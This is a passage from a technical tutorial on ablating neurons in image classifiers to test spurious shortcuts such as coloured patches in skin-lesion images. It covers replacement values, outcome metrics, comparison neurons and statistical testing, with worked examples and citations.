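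Mean replacement avoids extreme values, but the mean may itself be unusual. If a patch neuron's activation is about 0 on half of the images and about 0.8 on the rest, the mean of 0.4 is a value it almost never takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, therefore propose using the most common value instead. For the patch neuron, this would be its level on images with or without a patch, whichever is more frequent. The mean also depends on the images used to calculate it, so the experimenter should state whether those images included the concept.

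In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting neurons to their mean activation damaged small image classifiers more than setting them to zero.

Resampling always inserts a value that the neuron has taken before, but its combination with the other neurons' values may still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius r. Combining the first neuron's value at the circle's rightmost point with the second neuron's value at its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural point.

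Li and Janson address this by setting the neuron to the constant that does the least damage, meaning the one that keeps the altered network's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones. By this measure, no other replacement that ignores the image can do less damage. Resampling at random, for instance, averages the damage over many constants, so it can't do less than the best one. Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing.

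A test of this on GPT-2 small, a language model, used sentences where the model must identify who received an object. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as setting it to zero, 33.0% as much as setting it to its mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling it. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing, meaning that the replacement value gave the rest of the model false information. But these components were attention heads and entire processing blocks, whose outputs consist of many numbers. A single neuron outputs only one number, so it can carry much less false information.

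The choice of constant may matter less in image classifiers. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in a vision transformer and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zero or the mean, to 47.7% with the most common value, and to 39.3% with activations from images of random pixels. They suggest that most attention neurons have activations centred on zero, which would make the three constants nearly equal. The result may not apply to neurons after a ReLU, whose activations are never negative.

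Finding the best constant usually takes an optimisation procedure. *MIB* (2025), a set of benchmarks for methods of studying the inside of language models, starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps. For one neuron in an image classifier, trying 20 values across its normal range should be enough. In an earlier layer, this also shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of constant. The search doesn't help measure the concept effect in the penultimate layer, because every constant there removes the same amount.

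### The whole channel or one region

In a convolutional network, silencing a neuron normally means overwriting its whole feature map, as Morcos and colleagues did. This removes the neuron's response to everything in the picture, not just the patch. If the neuron also detects blue veins in the lesion, the change in the margin combines the effects of losing both responses.

The experimenter can instead overwrite only the positions where the patch appears. When the network averages each channel over its positions just before the last layer, the effect can again be calculated directly. On a 7 by 7 map, zeroing 6 positions changes the margin by −dᵢ/49 times the sum of their original activations.

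In deeper layers, however, each position responds to a large part of the image, so the region around the patch may contain information about the lesion, and information about the patch may have spread outside that region. In earlier layers, a block of zeros in the middle of a map can create an artificial edge that later filters detect. Overwriting a region of the same size elsewhere in the map is a useful control.

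### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether the neuron is necessary for an effect, and activation setting tests whether it is sufficient. A pair of images that differ only in the patch allows a clean version of both tests:

- **Necessity:** This is the test already described for earlier layers, with the patch present and the neuron held at its patch-free value. The part of the patch's effect that disappears depended on the neuron.
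- **Sufficiency:** Run the image without the patch, but give the neuron the activation it had with the patch. The neuron can produce whatever part of the effect now appears.

Geiger and colleagues call the quantity in the necessity test the indirect effect, a standard concept in causal inference. Both inserted values come from nearly the same picture, so they are less likely to be inconsistent with the network's other activations than a value from a random image.

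In the penultimate layer, the two tests give the same number, dᵢ times the change in activation. In earlier layers, their results can differ completely. Suppose two neurons detect the patch, and a later neuron fires if at least one of them is active. Each of the two is sufficient but not necessary, because either one alone activates the later neuron. If the later neuron fires only when both are active, each is necessary but not sufficient. Restoring either one to its patch-free value then removes the whole effect, so each has a share of 100%, and shares in earlier layers need not add up to 100%.

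Oskin applied a stricter test of sufficiency to a language model, keeping a few components at the position where the model makes its prediction and zeroing all the others there. 53 components accounted for 90% of a prediction. Removing 13 of them was enough to destroy the prediction, while keeping only 8 was enough to produce it. Eight randomly chosen components were never enough in 115 predictions. The correct number of neurons that a decision depends on therefore varies with the test.

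Forcing a neuron high is only informative if the value is realistic. In the penultimate layer, any neuron with a non-zero weight difference can reverse any two-class decision if its activation can take any value at all. The value at which the margin reaches zero is

c = zᵢ − margin/dᵢ

For an image with a margin of 2, the patch neuron with d = −0.4 and an activation of 0.2 would have to reach 5.2 to reverse the decision. If its activation never exceeds 1.5 on real images, the neuron cannot do this alone. Setting it to 10 would reverse the decision, but would not show how the classifier normally works.

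In earlier layers, an unrealistic value can also activate parts of the network that are inactive on real images. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which examples of class A score 0.25 or 0.5 and examples of class B score 0. When they added the average difference between the classes to the internal activations of a class B example, its score rose to 0.5. The entire increase passed through a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class, so the test did not show what makes natural examples score as A.

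It is sensible to set the neuron to values within its range on real images, such as its 5th and 95th percentiles, and to check whether this activates later neurons that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the altered activations differ from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts, because a change that seems harmless on one set of inputs can alter the output on another.

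### What a successful ablation entitles one to say

Geiger and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer the function of a brain region from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Their theory, causal abstraction, specifies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated network. The simple model behind an ablation experiment has three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the experimenter has removed the component. It has no variable for the concept itself. They conclude that ablation can test whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

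The claim that a classifier uses a spurious feature needs support from the image tests as well as from silencing the flagged neuron. If silencing the "coloured patch" neuron changes the margin, the classifier uses some information that the neuron carries, but this could be about the patch, the colour blue or a bright corner.

One of Oskin's examples shows that a component can be necessary for a prediction but have little to do with its content. The model predicted "likely", and the prediction changed when Oskin removed a unit that responds to past-tense verbs and mainly promotes word endings such as "ing". "Likely" ranked below 3,000th among the words this unit promotes.

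To find out how the classifier uses the patch, the experimenter needs a simple hypothesis to test. One is that the neuron encodes whether a patch is present, and the classifier lowers the margin by a fixed amount when there is one. If so, transferring the neuron's activation from any image with a patch to any image without one should lower the margin by that amount, regardless of the lesion. If the transfer has this effect for pale lesions but not for dark ones, the neuron may still be part of the shortcut, but the hypothesis is wrong.

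## Choosing the outcome to measure

After an ablation, the experimenter needs a number that summarizes how the altered network's outputs differ from the intact network's. The change in accuracy over the whole test set is a bad choice for a suspected shortcut. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same when accuracy on a few classes drops sharply, and it can fall when the classifier stops using a shortcut.

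### A dispute that turned on the score

In 2018 two groups ablated neurons in image classifiers and seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether specialised neurons matter. Morcos and colleagues studied neurons that respond mainly to one class. They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average on all the other classes. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a neuron that is active for only one class scores 1. They then set each neuron's activation to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images increased. Training minimises this loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

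In a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10's photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective neurons may mislead researchers. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result might not carry over to neurons that detect a feature such as a ruler.

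Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, but they also recorded accuracy for each class. One neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 points for "bedroom".

The two results are compatible because every class had 200 test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. The losses in "youth hostel" and "bedroom" amount to 76 of the 73,000 images, or 0.1 percentage points, which is about half of the overall drop.

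The bed neuron was not a rare case. Silencing a neuron that responded to waterfalls made the class "waterfall" lose 50 points, and silencing any one of more than half the neurons in the layer made at least one class lose more than 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. If an ablation changed the outcome for 10 of the 200 images in every class, at random and in either direction, the worst-affected class would typically lose about 5 points. Such random changes can't plausibly explain losses of 15, 23 or 50 points, especially as the affected classes match what the neurons respond to.

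Zhou and colleagues also silenced neurons in groups. For each class, they first removed the neuron whose loss lowered that class's score most, then the neuron whose loss lowered it most from there, and so on. On average, removing five neurons lowered the class's score by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. This gap is partly expected, because the procedure searches for the most damaging neurons. Still, the network relied on a handful of neurons in one layer for much of its ability to recognise a class, which would not have been visible in an overall score.

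Both groups were right about the outcome they had measured. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but they found it a fairly good guide to the damage in the worst-affected class, where removing more selective neurons did more harm.

A neuron's label can help predict which class an ablation will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to make this prediction using only the overlap between the neuron's activations and a list of annotated concepts. On neurons from two networks it had not seen before, the model was correct 39% of the time, far better than chance with 365 classes. It was still wrong for most neurons, so the experimenter should record the effect on every class, not just the one the label suggests.

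The size of these effects depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues greatly reduced the damage that any single neuron could do to a class by training with dropout, which switched off a random half of the layer's channels at each step. Batch normalisation also reduced this damage. A drop of 3 points might therefore be modest in one network and unusual in another.

### Accuracy by class and concept

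Per-class accuracy shows which classes depend on a neuron. But a shortcut links a concept to a class, so the test images have to be split by both. If a classifier treats coloured patches as evidence for "benign", silencing the neurons responsible should help it recognise malignant lesions with a patch. It should also lower accuracy on benign lesions with a patch, because some of its correct answers there relied partly on the patch.

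These gains and losses can offset each other in overall accuracy, which may even fall when an ablation makes the classifier rely less on a spurious feature. Suppose the usual combinations of class and background make up 95% of a test set, as in the Waterbirds training data. Before an ablation, the classifier is right on 95% of the usual combinations and 60% of the unusual ones; afterwards, it is right on 90% and 85%. Overall accuracy has fallen from 93.25% to 89.75%, although the classifier now relies much less on the background. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the neuron was useful and should stay.

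Nauta and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment shows how little a standard test set can reveal. Besides their original classifier, they trained a second on images in which an automatic editor had replaced the coloured patches with skin. In the table, sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions a classifier recognises, and specificity is the share of benign lesions it recognises.

| Test images | Original classifier | Trained without patches |
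| --- | --- | --- |
| All, sensitivity | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| All, specificity | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Benign with patch, specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch removed, specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, patch added, sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The two classifiers look almost equally good on the full test set but differ greatly on the edited images. No malignant image in the collection has a patch, so the group the shortcut harms most has to be created. Without that group, worst-group accuracy misses this harm just as overall accuracy does.

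In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They varied how strongly effusion was correlated in the training data with a shortcut, the direction of the X-ray beam, and then used an image generator to show what each X-ray would have looked like from the other direction. Switching the direction changed 11% of predictions with no correlation and 47% with the strongest correlation. The AUC on real X-rays, which measures how well a classifier ranks patients with effusion above those without, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten.

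Edited images have their own baseline, as the 11% shows. A classifier trained without the correlation had little reason to rely on beam direction, so some of those changes probably came from imperfections in the generated images.

Measuring accuracy by group is also a good way to check whether a repair fixed the intended problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a fireboat classifier with a planted shortcut, the jet of water that fireboats often spray. After a repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. The larger gain was on the images where the shortcut had hurt accuracy. A general improvement in the classifier would be less likely to produce this pattern, although images with a jet had little room to improve.

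Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses as a score for ablations. The smallest group is often tiny. In a group of 50 images, an accuracy of 46% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be noise. The ablation may also change which group is worst, which is a reason to report accuracy for every group. Images in a group can be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the experimenter needs the same images with and without the concept to isolate its contribution.

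### The concept effect and the share removed

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the concept effect, E, and defined it for any classifier output. The margin is one possible output, and E is then the average change in the margin.

The simplest experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows why a correlation in the data can't replace measuring how the prediction changes. Each image contained a single bar, which the network classified as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, so the concept effect was zero. But TCAV, a popular method that scores how sensitive a network is to a concept, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal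 and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class inflated the score.

To connect the concept effect to neurons, the experimenter measures it twice. The first measurement uses the intact network and gives E. The second uses the network with a set of neurons S ablated and gives E_S. Then

share removed = 1 − E_S / E

A share of 0% means that the patch moves the margin as much as it did before the ablation, and a share of 100% means that, on average, it no longer moves the margin. The ablated network must process both images in each pair, because comparing its output on patched images with the intact network's output on clean ones would mix the patch's effect with the ablation's other effects.

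Epidemiologists use the same formula. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* examined how much earlier drug use causes treatment to fail through drug-resistant virus. Its "proportion eliminated" is the share of the total effect of earlier drug use on treatment failure that would disappear if nobody had resistant virus. The patch corresponds to earlier drug use, the neuron to resistance and the diagnosis to treatment failure.

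Statisticians call the remaining effect, E_S, a controlled direct effect. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, illustrate it with a campaign to prevent childhood burns, which works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. If a city caps the temperature of every heater by law, the controlled direct effect is the effect the campaign still has under the cap. An ablation is like the law because it fixes the neuron's value for every image, and E_S is the effect the patch still has through other routes.

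Medical researchers who observe patients have to assume that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Experimenters don't need this assumption for a neural network, because they set the image and the neuron directly. The weak point is the image edit, since a badly pasted patch can introduce unintended changes to the image.

### A worked example with three neurons

Consider a classifier whose last layer receives only three neurons, A, B and C. For this example, the margin is the benign logit minus the malignant logit, so a positive margin means that the classifier predicts "benign":

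margin = 1·A + 2·B + 1·C − 2.5

A malignant lesion without a patch gives A = 0, B = 0.5 and C = 1. The margin is 0 + 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the classifier correctly predicts "malignant". Adding a coloured patch raises A to 2 and B to 1.5 and leaves C at 1. The margin becomes 2 + 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 3.5, so the classifier now wrongly predicts "benign". The concept effect is 3.5 − (−0.5) = 4.

| Intervention | Margin without patch | Margin with patch | Remaining effect | Share removed |
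| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | – |
| A set to 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 50% |
| B set to 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| C set to 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0% |
| A and B set to 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| A set to its mean, 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 50% |

Zeroing either A or B alone removes half of the patch's effect, but the patched lesion's margin stays positive, so the classifier still gets it wrong. Zeroing both makes the patched and unpatched margins equal, and the classifier diagnoses the patched lesion correctly. An experimenter who zeroed each neuron separately and checked only the predictions would conclude that neither matters, even though together they produce the patch's entire effect.

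Zeroing C, by contrast, lowers the margin by 1 on both the patched and the clean image, so the patch has as much influence as before. A change in the margin on patched images is therefore not evidence, by itself, that a neuron carries the patch's influence.

The last row uses mean replacement, which fixes A at its average. If half of the images have a patch, that average is 1. Fixing A at 1 instead of 0 raises both margins by 1, so the share removed stays at 50%. Any other constant would give the same share for a neuron in the last layer.

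The predictions do depend on the constant. Setting A to its mean removes half of the patch's influence, but it also raises the clean image's margin to 0.5, so the classifier now misdiagnoses a lesion it had got right. An auditor who wants to know what the neuron does can ignore this new error, but someone who wants to deploy the altered classifier can't. Shifting the constant −2.5 would correct the error without affecting the share of the patch's influence removed.

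Zeroing A and B removes the whole shortcut and corrects one of the two predictions. Setting A to its mean leaves half of the shortcut in place and makes a correct prediction wrong. Counting changed predictions makes the two interventions look equally powerful, because each changes one prediction.

### Margins, probabilities and changed predictions

A flip rate, the share of predictions that change, is easy to understand, but it depends on how far the images were from the decision boundary to begin with. When Nauta and colleagues removed the patches from benign images, the predicted probability of cancer rose for 99.7% of them, by 0.27 on average. Only 21.1% of the predictions changed, because most of these images had started near zero and the cut-off was 0.4. When they added patches to malignant images, 69.5% of the predictions changed. The patch affected the prediction for nearly every image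 in both tests, but the flip rates differ more than threefold.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports the same effect in language models. In two cases, ablating a group of components shrank the margin between the possible answers but left the top answer essentially unchanged. The paper recommends reporting both the margin and accuracy, since accuracy alone would not have shown the effect.

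Accuracy is also useless where a model is already failing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a model at the bottom of the accuracy scale can't score any lower, even if the probability of the correct answer falls further. With shortcuts, accuracy is more likely to miss an improvement. The classifier that Hesse and colleagues trained on synthetic patches recognised no malignant lesion that had a patch, so an ablation could remove a good part of the patch's effect without correcting a single diagnosis.

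Probabilities change gradually, so they avoid some of these problems, but they compress large margins. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 8 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.982, while an equal fall from 2 to −2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.12. An ablation that changes the margin equally for every image will therefore seem to matter only for images with small margins.

Measuring in probabilities also distorts the share of the effect removed. In the three-neuron example, adding the patch raises the probability of "benign" from 0.378 to 0.971. Zeroing A removes 26% of that increase, while setting A to its mean removes 49%. Both remove 50% of the effect when it is measured in margins. In probabilities, zeroing B also removes 26%, so the separate shares of A and B add up to only about half of the effect, although together A and B account for all of it.

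The choice of outcome can change the conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared probabilities and logit differences in experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. A ratio expressing the relative importance of one position in the prompt was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences. With another way of disturbing the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The paper also argues that probabilities can miss components that work against the correct answer.

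Average loss, the score used by Morcos and colleagues, is finer-grained than accuracy but can still hide an effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an ablation that changed the loss by 1.95 standard deviations and the target word's logit by 52.5. The paper recommends first checking that every score moves in the expected direction, then relying mainly on the target logit, with accuracy and loss as supporting evidence.

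For a classifier, the margin is usually a better outcome to measure than a single logit. If an ablation raises the benign and malignant logits by 3 each, the benign logit changes considerably, but the margin and the decision stay the same. However, the margin has no natural unit. An effect of 4 may be large in a network whose margins mostly lie between −5 and 5 and trivial in one where they reach 100, so it helps to report the typical spread of margins alongside E. The share removed avoids this problem because the unit cancels.

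*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a similar percentage for language models, the fraction of the difference between two answers' logits that an intervention removes. The two answers are tied at 100%, so the paper considers a value of about 50% significant even if hardly any answers change. This percentage divides by the model's whole preference for one answer, whereas the share removed divides only by the part of the margin that the concept causes.

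### Fixing the rival class

With more than two classes, the margin needs a definition. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. This is a natural measure of how safe a correct prediction is, but the class that the correct one is compared with may change during the experiment.

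Suppose a photograph has logits of 10 for "fiddler crab", 8 for "sandbar" and 7 for "hermit crab". An ablation lowers "sandbar" to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. Sharma's margin rises only from 2 to 3, because "hermit crab" is now the nearest rival. The margin between "fiddler crab" and "sandbar" rises from 2 to 5, and this is the margin to use when investigating whether the neuron links sand to "sandbar".

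*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) avoids this problem in language models by fixing two answers before the intervention: the dataset's reference answer and the rival that scores highest in the unaltered model. The same approach works for images. To test whether sand makes the classifier predict "fiddler crab", the experimenter can choose a rival class before the first ablation, such as the one the network most often confuses with "fiddler crab", and use that pair for every image. The paper also notes that the score difference between two fixed answers is meaningful even when the model's answer is wrong, which is important for shortcuts because the misclassified images are often the most informative.

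The margin over a single fixed rival class can miss effects on other classes. A neuron might raise the scores for "fiddler crab" and "hermit crab" equally relative to all other classes, which would leave the margin between the two unchanged. So it is sensible to check the flip rate over all classes as well, and to count predictions that become right separately from those that become wrong.

### Why shares need not add up in earlier layers

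The neurons' shares add up to 100% in the last layer but not necessarily in earlier layers, where a neuron's share can also depend on the value the experimenter fixes it at.

Take two neurons P and Q in an earlier layer, both of which go from 0 to 1 when a patch appears. A later neuron computes max(0, P + Q − 1), and the margin contains 4 times its output. Without a patch the later neuron outputs 0, and with a patch it outputs 1, so E is 4. Now hold P at a constant:

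- At 0, the later neuron stays at 0 with or without the patch. The share removed is 100%.
- At 0.5, the later neuron outputs 0.5 with the patch and 0 without it. The remaining effect is 2 and the share is 50%.
- At 1, the later neuron outputs 1 with the patch and 0 without it. The remaining effect is 4 and the share is 0%.

The same neuron accounts for all, half or none of the effect, depending on the constant.

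Shares can add up to more than 100% when neurons act one after another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical language-model circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Corrupting either component destroys the answer, so each would receive a share of 100%. Similarly, in an image classifier, an early neuron that detects bright colours might feed a later one that detects patches. If the whole effect passes through both, each has a share of 100%, and treating them as two separate shortcuts would be a mistake.

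The same dependence on the constant arises in medical statistics. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when an exposure and a mediator interact, the remaining effect depends on the level at which the mediator is held. Subtracting that effect from the total then no longer gives a meaningful estimate of the effect that runs through the mediator. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the experiment therefore supports the claim that half of the patch's effect disappeared when the neuron was held at a particular value, but not the stronger claim that the neuron carries half of the shortcut.

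Holding the neuron at its activation on the patch-free version of each image is usually most sensible. This keeps the clean margin unchanged, so any reduction in the effect comes from the patched image. In the example above, that activation is 0 and P's share is 100%. Repeating the measurement with the neuron held at its mean activation shows how much the result depends on this choice.

### When the ratio is unreliable

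Dividing by E can give a misleading percentage when E is small. If a patch moves the margin by 0.1 and an ablation reduces this to 0.02, the share removed is 80%, even though the classifier hardly relied on the shortcut in the first place. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of medical studies, warns against such percentages when the underlying effect is negligible. It also notes that they can fall below 0% or above 100%, and cites a simulation in which they were unstable with fewer than 500 participants. Pairs of nearly identical images are less noisy than groups of patients, so fewer than 500 pairs may well be enough, but this depends on how much the effect varies from image to image.

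For the same reason, the experimenter should average the effects before dividing. Suppose a patch moves the margin of one lesion by 4 and that of another by 0.1, and an ablation changes these effects to 2 and 0.2. The shares removed by the ablation are 50% and −100%, which average −25% and suggest that the ablation made the shortcut worse. Dividing the averages gives 1 − 1.1/2.05, or 46%, which describes the overall change much more fairly.

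An average can also hide opposite effects. If a patch raises the margin by 4 for half the lesions and lowers it by 4 for the other half, E is zero and the share is undefined, even though the patch affects every diagnosis. Plotting the individual differences will show this. It may then make sense to calculate E separately for each class, or for pale and dark lesions.

To estimate the uncertainty, one can draw image pairs at random with replacement, recompute both E and E_S on the same draw, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the resulting shares gives an interval. If it runs from 10% to 90%, the experiment has established little about the neuron's importance, whatever the central estimate.

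*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the result of an intervention depends on the replacement value, the score and the images that supply the reference activations, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit. To compare published shares for flagged neurons, a reader needs at least E and E_S themselves, the definition of the margin, the value at which each neuron was held and the number of image pairs in each class.

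## Comparing with other neurons

Silencing a large group of neurons usually changes a classifier's output, whatever the neurons detect. To interpret the change, an experimenter needs to compare it with the change from silencing other neurons. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, this comparison reverses the conclusion.

One study tested Tile2Vec, a system for recognising land cover in aerial photographs. A ResNet-18 turns each tile of land into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier sorts the list into one of 27 types. The researchers silenced the neurons whose concepts no other neuron shared, which they regarded as uninterpretable. Silencing them in the first layer, where they made up 23% of the neurons, lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 51.0%. Silencing the same number of random neurons lowered it further, to 45.0%, so the selected neurons mattered less than ordinary ones. Without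 this comparison, the first drop would have suggested that they were important.

The same pattern held in the other layers, where they silenced between 27% and 59% of the neurons:

| Layer | Original classifier, selected neurons | Original classifier, random neurons | Retrained classifier, selected neurons | Retrained classifier, random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.0% | 45.0% | 71.07% | 69.3% |
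| 2 | 49.5% | 47.0% | 71.54% | 68.96% |
| 3 | 70.5% | 66.6% | 71.75% | 70.13% |
| 4 | 56.0% | 49.5% | 72.04% | 69.95% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 56.0% | 71.76% | 70.99% |

In the last two columns, they trained a new classifier after silencing the neurons, and almost all the damage disappeared. Retraining tests whether the remaining neurons contain enough information for some classifier to do the task. To test whether an existing classifier relies on a flagged neuron, the experimenter has to silence the neuron and leave the classifier unchanged.

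Bai and colleagues give a single accuracy for the random neurons in each layer and don't report how much it varied, so the 2.5-point gap in layer 2 could be luck. But the selected neurons did less damage in all five layers, which would happen only 1 time in 32 if there were no real difference.

A null result also needs a comparison. Silencing 20 flagged neurons might change nothing simply because the network can lose 20 neurons without effect. The result is more informative if silencing 20 other neurons does clear damage.

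### Choosing the comparison neurons

The usual first comparison is with a random set of the same number of neurons from the same layer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used this control in language models, for sets of seven to nine neurons that seemed to be linked to false answers. Silencing these neurons significantly lowered accuracy, and silencing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the effect. However, the significance test compared the altered model with the intact one, so it shows only that silencing the neurons had an effect. A separate test is needed to show that this effect was larger than that of silencing random neurons.

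In the penultimate layer, the average share of the concept effect that random sets remove can be calculated in advance. The neurons' shares add up to 100%, so a random set of k neurons out of n removes k/n of the effect on average. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, 20 random ones remove about 1% on average. If 20 flagged neurons remove 50%, that is about fifty times the average for a random set. Random draws are still needed to measure how much the share varies between sets.

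Silencing the same number of other neurons may not be a fair comparison, because labelling tools work best on neurons with strong, distinctive activations. The flagged neurons may be more active than most or have larger outgoing weights, in which case silencing them would do more damage regardless of what they detect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses this in a language model by adding random features to the comparison set until the total signal removed is about as large as for the target set.

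In the penultimate layer of a two-class classifier, a simple measure of a neuron's typical influence is the absolute value of its weight difference times the standard deviation of its activation. A patch neuron with a weight difference of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25 scores 0.1, so a neuron with a weight difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would be a suitable match. The experimenter should measure the standard deviation on images without the patch. Otherwise, the patch neuron's response to the patch raises its score, and the neurons matched to it will be unusually influential for other reasons.

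Each kind of comparison tests a different alternative explanation:

| Comparison set | Alternative explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Random neurons, equal in number | Losing this many neurons always has this effect |
| Neurons matched on activity and outgoing weight | The flagged neurons are just more active or more strongly connected |
| Neurons with a different label, such as "blue veins" | Any neurons that detect something recognisable have this effect |
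| Random sets of increasing size | The flagged neurons are equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones |

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) used several of these controls to study small sets of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. Silencing the same number of random neurons in each type of component did far less damage. The paper also silenced increasingly large random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on all four benchmarks fell to zero only when nearly 10% of all neurons were silenced. Comparing the sizes of the keystone and random sets makes the size of the effect easy to understand.

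Sometimes the comparison neurons also have a large effect. *Prune to Probe* (2026), a study of when a reasoning model can stop early, rejects any case in which random interventions move the outcome substantially, even if the target neurons move it much further, because the model is then sensitive to disturbance in general. When the experiment measures a concept's effect, another possible explanation is that some of the random neurons also carry the concept but were not flagged. The experimenter can check this by measuring how the random neurons' activations change when the concept is added.

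### How many random sets, and how many tests

A single random set may be unusually harmless or harmful, so it is better to draw many and find out where the flagged set falls among them. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the flagged neurons are no different from random ones, is

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random sets)

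If 3 of 99 random sets do as much damage as the flagged set, p is 4/100, or 0.04. With five random sets, p can't be lower than 1/6, or 0.17, however large the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 draws are enough for p to fall below 0.05.

The formula uses ranks, which is safer than expressing the effect in standard deviations. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) silenced the neurons that responded most to particular elements of Python in a code-writing model, and compared them with 200 random sets of equal size. For 14 of 16 elements, silencing the selected neurons raised the model's loss more than silencing the random sets did on average. But a few random sets raised it far more than the rest. Such outliers inflate the standard deviation, so Wilam did not use it as the unit of comparison.

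More draws don't make up for a small number of test images, which leaves the measured accuracy imprecise for every set.

Testing many neurons creates false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper produces a similar result in a language model with random weights, where some internal signals appear to correlate with whether a film review is positive.

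Testing 2,048 neurons that have no effect on the classifier's decisions at a threshold of 0.05 yields about 102 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2,048 tests, the threshold becomes 0.000024, and a p-value that low requires about 41,000 random draws. For a shortlist of 12 flagged neurons, the threshold is 0.0042 and 239 draws are enough. Testing the 12 together as one set needs no correction, but it doesn't show which of them matter.

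The layer has only 2,047 other neurons to compare the flagged one with, so no neuron could pass the strictest threshold by rank. Reporting the rank itself is more useful, for example that the flagged neuron has the third-largest share of the concept effect in its layer.

A separate check is to repeat the whole procedure on a classifier that has no shortcut. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends networks with random weights, among other options. For testing a shortcut, a classifier trained on data in which the concept and the class are unrelated is probably better. If silencing the neurons flagged in that classifier reduces the concept's influence on the margin by as large an absolute amount, the original result is not evidence of a shortcut. The share removed would not work here, because it divides by the concept's effect, which is close to zero in that classifier.

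### Choosing neurons on one set of images and testing on another

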